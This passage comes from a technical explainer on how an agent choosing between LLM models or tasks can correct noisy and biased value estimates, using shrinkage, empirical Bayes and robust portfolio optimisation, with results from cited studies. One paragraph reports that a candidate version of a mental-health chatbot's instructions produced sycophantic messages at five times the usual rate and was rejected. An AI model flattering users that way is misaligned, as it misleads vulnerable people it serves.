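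The inaccurate tables also lead to underspending, because they make cheap models look good enough for work that more expensive models do better. Other systems overspend. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes "routing collapse", in which a system picks the most expensive model more and more often as its budget grows, even where a cheaper one would do. Small errors can decide the choice because the predicted scores are nearly tied. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) links the preference for expensive models mainly to persistent differences between the scores predicted for each model. Whether an agent spends too much or too little depends on which models its errors favour.

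Better estimates of average quality can't predict which individual tasks will succeed. On 150 paid software-management tasks, Khosravi and Huo found that choosing models by their estimated success rates reduced the total cost from $71,625 to $70,625. Knowing every task's outcome in advance would have reduced it to $35,625. The $35,000 difference is the most that better information could save, and the achievable saving may be smaller because some of the variation in outcomes may be unpredictable.

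### Why more samples may not help

Casacuberta and Hardt's sample sizes apply to noise, while the errors Khosravi and Huo study are mainly bias. Noise and bias affect a choice differently. Suppose one model has a true success rate of 70% and another 66%, and the agent picks the one with the higher measured rate.

| Tries per model | Wrong choice with an unbiased judge | Wrong choice if the judge overrates the weaker model by 6 points |
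|---|---|---|
| 25 | 38% | 56% |
| 400 | 11% | 73% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.1% | 99.9% |

With a biased judge, more tries make the agent more likely to choose the wrong model. The damage is limited, because once the noise is gone, a judge that overrates a model by 6 points can't rank it above a model that is more than 6 points better. But the judge may cause the same mistake on every workload where the two models are close.

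This limit appears in real data from KuaiRand. When Khosravi and Huo raised the number of random re-evaluations per option and workload from 30 to 100 and then to 300, the loss went from 1.57 likes per thousand requests to 1.48 and then 1.49. Removing selection bias perfectly left a loss of 2.01, more than the 1.76 from using the raw log. They explain that the two biases had partly cancelled each other, so removing one exposed the other. The raw log's figure has a standard error of 0.14, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

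Casacuberta and Hardt's reasoning requires only that each estimate be within ρ of the truth, so it applies to bias too, although more samples can't bring ρ below the size of the bias. With evenly spread values and half the options funded, the worst pattern of errors replaces the options up to ρ above the cut-off with those up to ρ below it. This lowers the total value by ρ², averaged over all options. Errors of up to 0.064 either way, which could differ by 0.128 between two options, would reduce the best total by at most 1.1%. Errors of up to 0.168, which corresponds to the LMArena figure, could reduce it by 7.5%.

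Selection bias can cause more loss than the judge's bias. In LLMRouterBench simulations without a shared budget, Khosravi and Huo added an artificial bias to the scores. A perfect correction for selection left a loss of 0.003, compared with 0.034 for CASE. Doubling the artificial bias raised the loss under perfect correction to 0.007. Most of CASE's remaining loss came from selection bias, because a single correction per model misses errors that vary between workloads. Selection bias is easier to fix if the agent records the probability with which it chose each model, because it can then reweight its own log. In these simulations, reweighting worked about as well as CASE and needed no extra runs.

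Khosravi and Huo acknowledge several limitations. Their test protects an assignment only against errors within the range the user supplies, and it can't show that the true table lies within that range. It also doesn't account for sampling error in the estimates at the centre of the range. Most of their experiments replay recorded benchmark results rather than test live use. When the true outcomes are unavailable, the user has to assume how biased the judge might be.

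An agent can measure a judge's bias by comparing some of the judge's verdicts with true outcomes. If the judge is wrong about 20% of answers, the agent needs roughly 440 checked answers per model before a 6-point difference in bias between two models exceeds two standard errors. The agent can reduce this work by checking only the models and workloads that could still affect its decision.

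## How does shrinkage correct the estimates?

Shrinkage moves each estimate towards a value that was plausible before any results came in, and it moves noisy estimates further than precise ones. When the true values and the estimation errors are both normally distributed, an exact formula gives the size of the correction.

Let an option's true value v come from a prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and let the estimate x equal v plus noise with standard deviation σ. A candidate for v is less plausible the further it lies from m relative to τ, and the further it lies from x relative to σ. The most plausible value minimises

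(v − m)²/τ² + (x − v)²/σ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (v − m)/τ² = (x − v)/σ². Solving for v gives the posterior mean, which for a normal distribution is also the most plausible value:

posterior mean = m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (x − m).

The fraction in square brackets is the weight on the estimate. It is close to 1 when the options' true values vary far more than the noise, and close to 0 when most of the differences between estimates are noise.

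The formula can reverse a ranking. Here the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Option | Estimate | Noise (σ) | Weight on the estimate | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 | 6.0 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 | 7.4 |

A has the higher estimate, but the agent should choose B. There is still a 24% chance that A is really the better option.

This correction also removes the optimizer's curse, provided the prior is right. The posterior mean is the average true value given everything the agent has seen, so it is still right on average for whichever option the agent uses those data to choose. Suppose there are ten options, and their true values and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 2.18 above the prior mean, while the true value of that option averages only 1.09 above it. Shrinkage halves the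 estimate's distance from the prior mean, so the corrected estimate also averages 1.09 above it.

However, the agent has to use all the evidence. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. A company that tests many different changes and launches the best one needs no correction beyond a good prior. If a company instead tests one change many times and looks only at the tests the change passed, it needs a further correction, because the failed tests were also evidence about that change.

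### When the ranking stays the same

As shown earlier, estimates that are equally noisy and share a prior keep their order after shrinkage, but the forecast and any split computed from their values still change.

Two tasks have the square-root returns used earlier and are estimated at 8 and 4. The prior mean is 5, and τ and σ are both 2.

| Values used | Split | Total the agent expects | Total it gets on average |
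|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 8 and 4 | 80/20 | 8.94 | 7.83 |
| Corrected: 6.5 and 4.5 | 68/32 | 7.91 | 7.91 |

The better split improves the return by only 1%, while the raw forecast is 14% too high. If the whole job costs 8.5, an agent using the raw figures would accept it and lose money.

### Learning the prior from the options

An agent rarely knows m and τ in advance, but it can estimate both from the options it is comparing, a method called *empirical Bayes*. It uses the average of the estimates as m. The estimates vary partly because the options differ and partly because of noise, so their variance is about τ² + σ², and subtracting σ² gives an estimate of τ².

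For example, suppose an agent tries ten methods 16 times each, and their measured success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 12.5 points, so τ², the estimated variance of the true rates, is about 225 − 156 = 69. The weight on each method's own measured rate is then 69/225 ≈ 0.31, and a method that scored 75% gets a corrected rate of 50 + 0.31 × 25 ≈ 58%.

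Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that shrinkage can help even if the true values don't come from a normal prior. In the version that shrinks K estimates towards their own average x̄, the weight is

1 − (K − 3)σ²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

This form of shrinkage gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are, if there are at least four options and the noise is normal with the same known variance for each. In the example, the weight is 0.46, which puts the leading method at 61% instead of 58%. The two answers differ because ten options provide little information about the spread of true values.

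James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error but not the error for each option. Suppose nine options are worth 0, one is worth 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Shrinkage reduces the expected total squared error by about 17%, but the estimate for the best option averages about 4 instead of 5. Berman and colleagues list this as a limitation of empirical Bayes, along with the difficulty of estimating the spread from few options.

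That difficulty is severe with only two options. In Berman and colleagues' version, the estimated τ² is zero whenever the two averages differ by less than one standard error of their difference. Both options then get the same corrected value, so the agent has to use the raw averages to choose between them. This happens 68% of the time if the options are equally good, and 48% of the time if their true values differ by one standard error.

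### Eight rounds of prompt changes

In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used empirical Bayes to estimate how much Ash, a live mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, had improved. SAGE is a set of AI agents that analyse a chatbot's conversations and write new versions of its instructions. In each of eight cycles, the team tested one to three new versions against the current one for about 48 hours. It adopted the version with the largest measured gain in next-day retention (the share of users who return the following day), as long as the gain was positive and the version passed safety checks. The team adopted a new version in seven of the eight cycles.

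Multiplying the seven measured gains together gives an improvement of 29.4%. To correct this figure, Zhu and colleagues fitted a prior to all 19 candidates, including those they rejected. The candidates' true gains had an estimated mean of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88 points, while the average standard error of a measured gain was 3.05 points. Shrinkage reduced the estimated total improvement to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A separate correction based on simulating the selection process gave 11.1%.

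| Cycle | Measured gain | Corrected gain | Standard error (points) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.91% | 1.63% | 5.00 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5.12% | 2.56% | 2.43 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.09% | 1.91% | 2.16 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 6.53% | 2.53% | 3.07 | 0.27 |

Cycle 7 had about half the measured gain of cycle 1 but a larger corrected gain, for the same reason that option B beats option A.

The corrected total of 13.2% depends heavily on the prior mean. Seven candidates with the average gain of 1.02% would together give 7.4%, more than half of that total. The prior mean is estimated from only nineteen noisy results, so its standard error is about 0.8 points. With a prior mean of zero and the same spread, the corrected total would be 7.7%. Zhu and colleagues treat the fitted prior as exact when they compute their interval. Allowing for the uncertainty in its mean would widen the interval to roughly 1% to 27%.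 Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but they don't count this as confirmation because other things about the app were changing too.

Shrinkage changed only the forecast here, because the team used measured gains to decide which versions to adopt. Using corrected gains could have changed some decisions. A candidate measured at −1% with a standard error of 3 points would have a corrected gain of about +0.45%, so the team would have adopted it if no other candidate had a higher corrected gain. Whether that would have been wise again depends on the prior mean.

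### Outliers and mixed populations

A normal prior assigns very low probability to exceptional options. With a prior mean of 0 and both τ and σ equal to 1, it shrinks an estimate of 10 to 5. This reduction is far too large if a few tasks are worth ten times as much as the rest.

Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, deal with this by giving each option its own prior variance, which grows with the size of its estimate. When the prior mean is zero, they replace τ² with (x² + τ²)/4. Small estimates then shrink more than under a common prior, and very large ones hardly shrink at all:

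| Estimate (τ = σ = 1) | Corrected with a common prior | Corrected with the hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

In a shorter first version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) tested the hybrid method on 167 experiments that Meta had later repeated on new samples. The raw estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.280 thousandths on average. Shrinkage with a common prior reduced the average difference by 12%, to 1.121, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%, to 1.012. No method could have reduced it to zero, because the repeat results are noisy too. The 90% intervals had a coverage of 92% for the raw estimates and 91% for both kinds of shrinkage, so on these data shrinkage improved the estimates but not the coverage.

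The hybrid method's weakness is that it infers that an option is exceptional from the same estimate that luck may have inflated. In the 2026 paper's simulations, the common prior did better when the true effects were normally distributed and the prior was correct. The common prior did worse as the tails grew heavier, and with very heavy tails it was worse than no shrinkage. It also did badly when the true effects averaged well above the assumed prior mean of zero.

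A third problem in those simulations was hidden selection. An experiment had to do well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, to be selected, but the analysis used only one. When the true effects on the two measures are correlated, a good result on clicks is evidence that the effect on revenue is real. A correction that leaves out the clicks result shrinks the revenue estimate too far. An agent that picks tasks by both a test score and a user rating should use both in its forecast.

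*Tweedie's formula*, which Zhu and colleagues cite, avoids assuming any particular shape for the prior. It corrects an estimate x to

x + σ² × (slope of log f at x),

where f is the density of the estimates across all options. Where higher estimates are rarer, the slope is negative and the correction is downwards. For a normal prior, the formula reduces to the rule at the start of this section. But the agent needs many options to measure the slope, and it has the fewest where it needs them most, among the highest estimates.

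A prior can also fail because it pools unlike options. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are routine, with success rates around 80%, and half are hard, with rates around 20%. Within each group, the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise in each estimate is 15 points. A hard task that scores 40% should be corrected to 22%. A prior fitted to all the tasks together has a mean of 50% and a large spread, so it moves the estimate up to 42%. Separate priors fix this, but each is fitted to fewer tasks.

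### Correcting the choice or the forecast

Berman and colleagues' simulations show that the best correction depends on what the agent needs. One set imitates Optimizely, a platform for online experiments. In this set, 82% of new versions have no effect, and 5,700 visitors are split equally among two to ten versions.

| Aim | Method recommended |
|---|---|
| Choose the best version | Uncorrected averages |
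| Make a forecast that is right on average | Cross-fitting |
| Make a forecast with a small squared error | Shrinkage |
| Give a 95% interval that contains the true value 95% of the time | Empirical likelihood |

Shrinkage leaves more bias than cross-fitting but has lower squared error, because cross-fitting splits the data, which makes its forecasts more variable. Shrinkage also had lower squared error than corrections based on resampling the data when there were few versions, but those corrections did better with more versions. Empirical likelihood, which Berman and colleagues adapted to this problem, builds an interval without assuming that the data are normal.

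Holding data back for the forecast can lead to worse choices if the held-back data isn't used to choose. With 50 users per version and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, choosing on half the data instead of all of it raises the average regret from 0.032 to 0.048 standard deviations.

The advice to choose by uncorrected averages doesn't apply to every agent. Berman and colleagues gave each version the same number of users, so the estimates were about equally noisy and shrinkage could do little to improve the ranking. Like the agent choosing between A and B, an agent that has tried one method 200 times and another five times has unequally noisy estimates, so the correction can change which option it should pick.

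### Shrinkage in portfolios

The mean-variance rule is especially sensitive to errors in the differences between options, so shrinking the estimated means towards a common value can change the split a great deal. Philippe Jorion's *Bayes-Stein* method of 1986 uses as its target the estimated return r₀ of the portfolio with the lowest variance. As Yadav, Sharma and Mehra (2026), in *Shrinkage Estimators for Mean and Covariance*, set it out, the weight on the target is

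(N + 2)/(N + 2 + TD),

where N is the number of assets, T is the number of observations, and D measures how far the average returns lie from r₀, after allowing for variances and correlations. With ten assets, 120 months and D = 0.1, the weight is one half.

Multiplying the shrunken means by the inverse covariance matrix gives a mixture of the original mean-variance allocation and the lowest-variance allocation. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, estimated values of 1.1 and 1.0 produced a 95/5 split. Moving both estimates halfway to their average of 1.05 changes the split to 73/27.

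Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf applied the same idea to the covariance matrix in 2003 and 2004. They take a weighted average of the sample matrix and a simpler target, such as one in which every pair of assets has the same correlation. The target gets more weight when the sample covariances are noisy and less when they are far from the target. This keeps the mean-variance rule from putting large weights on combinations of assets that look almost riskless only by chance. In the 95/5 example, reducing the estimated correlation from 0.9 to 0.63 would change the split to 60/40. With a suitable target, the averaged matrix also has an inverse even when there are more options than observations, so an agent with five past runs of each of ten tasks can at least apply the formula.

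In the early 1990s, Fischer Black and Robert Litterman derived a prior from the market. They worked out which expected returns would make the market's existing shares optimal, then combined those returns with an investor's own forecasts, giving more weight to the forecasts the investor trusted most. An investor with no forecasts holds the market portfolio. An agent could use a default split as its prior in the same way. If each task's return grows with the square root of its budget, a default of 60/40 implies that the first task is worth 1.22 times as much as the second. If the agent's own estimate of that ratio is 2 and it averages the two ratios, the split becomes 72/28 instead of the 80/20 its own estimate would give.

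An agent that may leave budget unspent can also scale down the whole allocation. Let it spend a fraction c of what the mean-variance formula recommends. Using the earlier notation, with the covariances known, its average utility is

cθ²/γ − c²(θ² + N/T)/(2γ).

This is highest at

c = θ²/(θ² + N/T),

which has the same form as the shrinkage weight, with θ² as the signal and N/T as the noise. For ten assets with a monthly θ of 0.2 and 120 months of data, c is 0.32. The unscaled rule would leave the investor worse off than not investing, by 108% of the best possible utility, while the scaled one achieves 32% of it. In practice the investor has to estimate θ as well, which reduces the gain. Scaling also does nothing for an agent that must spend its whole budget, because the shares stay the same.

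Yadav and colleagues compared five methods of estimating mean returns and eleven methods of estimating covariances in six stock markets, which ranged in size from the 30 companies of the Dow Jones index to 1,451 Japanese companies. They used daily prices from 2012 to 2024, made each estimate from one year of data, held each portfolio for three, six or twelve months, and did not allow short selling. Only eight of the covariance methods worked in the three largest markets, where there were more companies than days of data.

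Shrinking the covariances helped most consistently. Across ten measures of return, risk and turnover, the best all-round portfolio minimised variance without using the means. It used a Ledoit-Wolf covariance matrix, shrunk towards a target in which all assets have the same variance and all pairs have the same covariance. The standard mean-variance rule with uncorrected means and covariances never ranked in the top ten. For investors who cared mainly about returns, the best all-round choice combined the same shrunken matrix with plain average returns rather than shrunken ones. For these investors, the choice of mean estimate mattered more in the three smaller markets, and the choice of covariance estimate in the larger ones.

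This is weak evidence against shrinking means. The scoring method weights the measures separately for each portfolio to maximize its score, so in the ranking for returns a portfolio could score well on a high average return alone. The data also include only companies that were still in their index in June 2024, which excludes many failures. Yadav and colleagues picked the winners from 48 or 66 portfolios per market using the same results they then compared with standard methods, so the winners' scores are subject to the optimizer's curse.

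### Bias that shrinkage leaves in place

Shrinkage corrects for noise but reduces bias only by accident. If a judge model scores every option 6 points too high and the agent learns its prior from the same judge's scores, the prior mean is also 6 points too high, so shrinking toward it leaves the full 6-point bias in place.

If the judge overrates only one option, shrinkage removes part of the error, but less of it as data accumulate. Suppose the judge overrates that option by 6 points, the true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the agent has an independent, correct prior mean. After 25 tries, the noise is about 10 points and the observed rate gets a weight of 0.39, so 2.3 points of the error remain. After 2,500 tries, the weight is 0.98 and 5.9 points remain.

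The agent can allow for such biases if checks against true outcomes have shown how large they usually are. If the biases average zero across options and have a standard deviation of δ, the agent can add δ² to the noise variance. With δ = 6, the weight cannot exceed 64/(64 + 36) = 0.64, however many tries the agent makes.

Shrinkage does not help when the recorded score leaves out something that matters. In Ash's fourth cycle, a version written for shorter replies had acceptable retention, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the version then in use. Zhu and colleagues rejected it because they measured sycophancy separately. They would not have found the problem by estimating retention more precisely.

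## What does robust optimisation do with uncertain values?

Shrinkage replaces each estimate with a single corrected number. Robust optimisation works with a whole range of values that the options might have. The agent puts these in an *uncertainty set* U and chooses the shares whose lowest possible total is highest:

maximise over w the minimum of Σ wᵢμᵢ over all μ in U, subject to Σ wᵢ = 1.

In robust optimisation, the agent has to decide which values are possible, but not how likely each one is. It then uses this set of possible values to choose an assignment, whereas Khosravi and Huo's adverse table tests an assignment against such a set after the agent has picked it.

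### An interval for each option

Suppose option A has an estimated value of 10, plus or minus 8, and option B has 8, plus or minus 2. Shares can't be negative, so the worst case for any split is that both values are at their lower ends. The agent therefore plans as if A were worth 2 and B were worth 6. It gives B the whole budget, which guarantees at least 6 per unit. If the estimates are right on average, B yields an average of 8 per unit, which is 2 less than A would have yielded.

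The lower ends also decide the split when returns diminish. On the square-root curve, where shares are proportional to squared values, the estimates of 10 and 8 give a 61/39 split and the lower ends give 10/90. If both intervals were plus or minus 2, the lower ends would be 8 and 6 and the split would be 64/36. This is more uneven than 61/39, even though the agent is more cautious, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate increases the ratio between them. Shrinking the estimates towards their average would reduce that ratio.

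*Robust Portfolio Selection Problems* (Ghahtarani, Saif and Ghasemi, 2021), a review of the field, traces the interval method to Soyster in 1973 and describes it as too conservative because it assumes that every value is at its worst at the same time. Bertsimas and Sim relaxed this assumption in 2004 by limiting the total deviation. If only one of the two values can fall to its lower end, the best split gives A 20% of the budget and guarantees a total of 6.8. The estimated total at that split is 8.4, and a fall in either value to its lower end would reduce it by 1.6.

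### An ellipsoid around the estimates

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proposed another set in 1998, which contains every list of values μ with

(μ − μ̂)′Ω⁻¹(μ − μ̂) ≤ κ².

Here μ̂ is the list of estimates, Ω is the covariance matrix of the estimation errors, and κ determines how large the set is. When the errors are independent, the squares of the errors, each measured in standard errors, must add up to at most κ². One estimate can be wrong by κ standard errors only if all the others are exact.

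For a given split w, an error e in the values changes the total by w′e. Write e as Ω^½u, where u is a list of numbers whose length, the square root of its sum of squares, is at most κ. The change is then the product of Ω^½w and u, which is lowest when u points directly away from Ω^½w and has its full length. The lowest total is therefore

w′μ̂ − κ√(w′Ωw).

The square root is the standard error of the estimated total, so the agent scores each split by its estimated value minus κ standard errors. An upper-confidence rule adds a bonus for uncertainty instead. The robust rule leaves out the value of what the agent could learn from a split, so it suits decisions that the agent can't revise.

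Let A have a standard error of 4 and B a standard error of 1, with independent errors:

| κ | A's share | Estimated value | Lowest value in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 10.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.6 | 38% | 8.76 | 7.78 |
| 1 | 19% | 8.38 | 7.27 |
| 2 | 12% | 8.24 | 6.24 |
| Without limit | 6% | 8.12 | Without limit |

The penalty cuts the share of A, the poorly estimated option, but never to zero, because a small amount spent on an option with independent errors barely raises the standard error of the total. The allocation can also depend heavily on κ. In the table, raising κ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves more than 60% of the budget.

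A common choice of κ makes the set contain all the true values with 95% probability. If the errors are normal, this requires a κ of 2.4 for two options and 4.3 for ten. For a split fixed in advance, a κ of 1.6 would be enough to limit the chance of falling below the guaranteed total to 5%. The larger values cover every possible split at once, including one the agent picked because its estimates happened to be too high.

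### What Ω should contain

Ceria and Stubbs argued in 2006 that investors should distinguish the covariance of estimation errors from the covariance of returns. The distinction matters because the two matrices are proportional when the agent observes every option in the same T rounds. Then Ω = Σ/T, and adding the robust penalty to the mean-variance rule gives the condition

μ̂ = (γ + κ/(s√T)) Σw,

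where s is the standard deviation of the total result. The solution has the same proportions as the ordinary one, Σ⁻¹μ̂. Only the amounts change: if the agent may leave budget unspent, it multiplies all of them by

1 − κ/(θ̂√T),

where θ̂ is the highest Sharpe ratio that the estimates promise. If this factor is negative, the agent spends nothing. With ten assets, 120 months of data and a 95% set, the investor stays out of the market unless θ̂ exceeds 0.39 a month.

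In the earlier example of two options with a correlation of 0.9 and estimates of 1.1 and 1.0, the unprotected split was 95/5. With κ = 2 and 15 shared rounds, the robust rule cuts total spending by 47% without changing the split. If the agent tests each option in 15 separate runs, the errors are independent and the robust split is 56/44. Only shared rounds compare the options precisely, so an agent that used Σ/T for separate runs would leave its least reliable comparison unprotected.

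An agent that must spend its whole budget can't reduce every allocation. When Ω is proportional to Σ, the penalty acts like a larger γ and moves the agent's split towards the one with the lowest variance. Garlappi, Uppal and Wang developed a related method in 2007 for an investor who considers several priors and plans for the least favourable one. Noguer i Alonso describes their portfolios as moving from the ordinary optimum towards conservative diversification as confidence in the estimates falls.

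Errors can also come from a shared cause. Goldfarb and Iyengar (2003) used a model in which a few common factors drive all returns, and built the uncertainty sets from the confidence regions of the regressions that fit the model. An agent whose tasks all rely on one tool could treat the tool's reliability as such a factor. An error in estimating that reliability would then raise or lower the estimated values of all the tasks together.

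None of these sets covers bias unless the agent adds an allowance for it. After 2,500 tries of a task that succeeds half the time, the standard error is 1 percentage point, so an interval of two standard errors on each side is too narrow to cover a judge's bias of 6 points. Widening the interval to 8 points on each side would cover both the sampling error and the bias. The agent needs only an upper limit on the bias to do this, whereas shrinkage requires knowing how biases are distributed.

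### When the set grows without limit

If all the errors are independent and have the same standard error, the penalty is proportional to √(Σ wᵢ²), which is smallest for an equal split. As κ grows, the penalty outweighs any differences between the estimates and the shares become equal. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2012), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, prove a more general result for an investor who minimises the worst-case risk over all probability distributions within some distance of an estimated one. For a broad class of risk measures, the best portfolio approaches the equal split as that distance grows. They also show this convergence on market data.

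Sometimes the robust split gets close to equal only when the estimates are very uncertain. With estimates of 10 and 8, equal standard errors, and κ times the standard error equal to 10, the split is still 57/43, even though the uncertainty set includes the possibility that the first option is worth nothing.

The result also depends on how the set grows. With equally wide intervals, the first option gets the whole budget however wide they become, because 10 − k is always more than 8 − k. The result also requires the options to be about equally uncertain. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, applies the result to donations and notes that doing nothing is then one of the N options and gets 1/N of the budget. But if an agent knows exactly what unspent tokens are worth, a worst-case rule saves the whole budget once the set around the other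 options is large enough.

Sometimes the agent is unsure only about how the options are related. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, point out that investors can often estimate each asset's own distribution accurately. Suppose two tasks have equal values and known standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. If their results are independent, the lowest-variance split gives 59% of the budget to the first task and 41% to the second. If the agent knows nothing about their correlation, the worst case is that they always do well or badly together. Dividing the budget then no longer reduces the risk, and the safest choice is to put everything into the first task. This kind of ambiguity therefore leads the agent to concentrate its budget rather than split it equally.

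### Sets of distributions

*Distributionally robust optimisation* uses a set of probability distributions instead of a set of lists of values. The agent chooses the split with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. The idea goes back to Scarf in 1958. Some sets contain every distribution with given properties, such as a particular mean and variance, and others contain every distribution close to the observed results.

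The measure of closeness matters when data are scarce. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the agent can only reweight results that are possible under the starting distribution. If it starts from its own records of five successes and no failures, every distribution in the set gives success a probability of 1. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the observed results would have to move, so a set based on it can include failures the agent has never seen.

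Hu derives solvable forms of the mean-variance problem for both kinds of set. For a Wasserstein set that allows a mean squared shift of δ, Blanchet and colleagues had shown that the worst-case average return and standard deviation are

w′μ̂ − √δ‖w‖ and √(w′Σ̂w) + √δ‖w‖,

where Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix and ‖w‖ is √(Σ wᵢ²) if the distance between results is the ordinary one. Protection against unknown distributions thus becomes a penalty on uneven shares, the same one that leads to the equal split. The equivalence is less simple when the agent maximises a weighted sum of expected value and variance, because the extra term then also depends on the observed results.

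Hu also proves that the sampling error in the optimal value of the ordinary mean-variance problem shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and that adding a penalty on the shares doesn't change this rate, though it may reduce the error at a given sample size. Hu did not test the robust versions in experiments.

### Less cautious criteria

*Minimax regret* chooses the allocation whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the interval example, A is worth between 2 and 18 and B between 6 and 10. If the agent funds only B, its regret could be as high as 12, when A is worth 18 and B is worth 6. If it funds only A, its regret is at most 8, when A is worth 2 and B is worth 10. Minimax regret therefore picks A, while the worst-case rule picks B. If the agent can divide the budget, giving A 60% limits the regret to 4.8, whichever option turns out to be worth more.

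With two all-or-nothing options, minimax regret always picks the one whose interval has the higher midpoint. An interval's width therefore matters only if the interval isn't centred on the estimate. For example, an agent that tends to underestimate costs might estimate A's value at 10 but give it an interval of 2 to 12. If B's interval is 6 to 10, the largest possible regret is 8 from choosing A and 6 from choosing B, so the agent picks B.

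A drawback of minimax regret is that an option the agent doesn't choose can change its choice between the others. If the agent also has an option C worth between 0 and 20, the largest regret becomes 18 for A, 14 for B and 18 for C, so the agent switches from A to B. Ghahtarani and colleagues report that minimax regret performs better on average than the worst-case rule but is much harder to compute.

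Robust optimisation can also use a *net-zero adjustment*, which requires every reduction in one value to be matched by an increase elsewhere. Suppose two options have estimated values of 10 and 8, and each estimate may be wrong by up to 2. Under the interval rule, the agent compares the worst cases, 8 and 6, and funds only the first option. Under the net-zero adjustment, the most extreme values are 8 and 10 or 12 and 6. Funding only the first option guarantees 8, funding only the second guarantees 6, and an equal split yields 9 in both cases. If the errors were at most 0.5, they couldn't reverse the ranking, and the first option would get everything. The adjustment removes errors that all options share and protects the agent against errors in the differences between them.

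### Is it shrinkage under another name?

The best split for an ellipsoid is also the best ordinary split for one list of values, the worst in the set. In the example with κ = 2, these values are 6.24 for both A and B, which is why the agent is willing to divide its budget. Scherer (2007) argued in *Can robust portfolio optimisation help to build better portfolios?* that robust optimisation is therefore a form of Bayesian shrinkage and performs no better than older methods. *Robust Portfolio Optimisation and Estimation Error* makes the same case and adds that the implied shrinkage is hard to control. Results depend largely on the investor's assumed aversion to uncertainty, and there is no guideline for setting it.

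The equivalence is clear when Ω is proportional to Σ, because the robust portfolio is then a mixture of the mean-variance and lowest-variance portfolios, as in the Bayes-Stein method. Any κ corresponds to some amount of shrinkage, and shrinkage methods at least estimate that amount from the data.

Ceria and Stubbs's distinction between the two matrices limits the criticism, because the methods can disagree when some options are less well tested than others. Suppose A's estimate is 7 with a standard error of 4, B's is 8 with a standard error of 1, and similar options have averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Shrinkage raises A to 9.4 and B to 8.4, so the agent funds A. The robust rule with κ = 2 gives A only 3% of the budget, because it counts uncertainty only against an option. Shrinkage makes better use of the evidence if the agent trusts the average of 10. The robust rule does not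 need a prior, which is an advantage if the agent has no comparable options or the average may be biased.

### Choosing the size of the set from a target

A recent method addresses the complaint about arbitrary set sizes by solving for the size. The agent chooses a target result and finds the split that meets it for every value in the largest possible set. If the target is 6 per unit in the original A/B example, the best split gives A one ninth of the budget and meets the target for any κ up to 2.24. The agent still has to choose the target, but a figure such as the least a job must deliver is easier to justify than a value of κ.

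Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Portfolio Selection by Joint Estimation-Robustness Optimization with the Return and Risk Constraints*, study this method for portfolios, using a set shaped by the covariance of returns. With only a return target, the method selects the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, calculated with the target in place of the riskless return. They prove that when the investor also faces a limit on risk and must spend the whole budget, the chosen portfolio has the lowest estimated variance for its estimated return. They present this efficiency as a surprising strength, but it also means that the ordinary mean-variance rule would choose the same portfolio for some γ, from the same uncorrected estimates.

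They compared the methods in six stock markets, with no short selling. Each week in 2022 and 2023, they estimated the inputs from the previous 156 weeks of data and recorded the next return. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

| Market (companies) | Lowest variance | 95% ellipsoid | Ellipsoid sized by the joint method | Mean-variance | Joint method, return and risk targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
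| DAX (27) | 0.18 | 0.11 | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Hang Seng (67) | −1.04 | −1.06 | 1.97 | 2.52 | 1.62 |
| NASDAQ 100 (90) | −0.05 | −0.06 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| S&P 500 (485) | −0.69 | −0.70 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 2.32 |
| Russell 1000 (859) | −0.42 | −0.43 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.13 |
| Russell 2000 (1,214) | −0.67 | −0.69 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The 95% ellipsoid performed almost exactly like the lowest-variance portfolio, as the theory predicts for a very large set. On the S&P 500 stocks, the robust portfolios met both targets when the size parameter was between 0.003 and 0.047, but the 95% rule sets it to about 537. With the size from the joint method, the results were close to those of the plain mean-variance rule, but higher in only one market, by less than 0.01.

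The comparison can't show which method is best. With two years of returns, each annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of at least 0.7. The lowest-variance portfolios have a reported standard deviation of about 3%, which is implausibly low for a year of share returns, so the Sharpe ratios may be too far from zero. The return-only version of the joint method had the highest average Sharpe ratio, 1.69 compared with 1.56 for mean-variance, but that version maximises the Sharpe ratio using raw estimates. All the ellipsoids had the same shape as the return covariance, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform for an agent that has tested some options much more than others.

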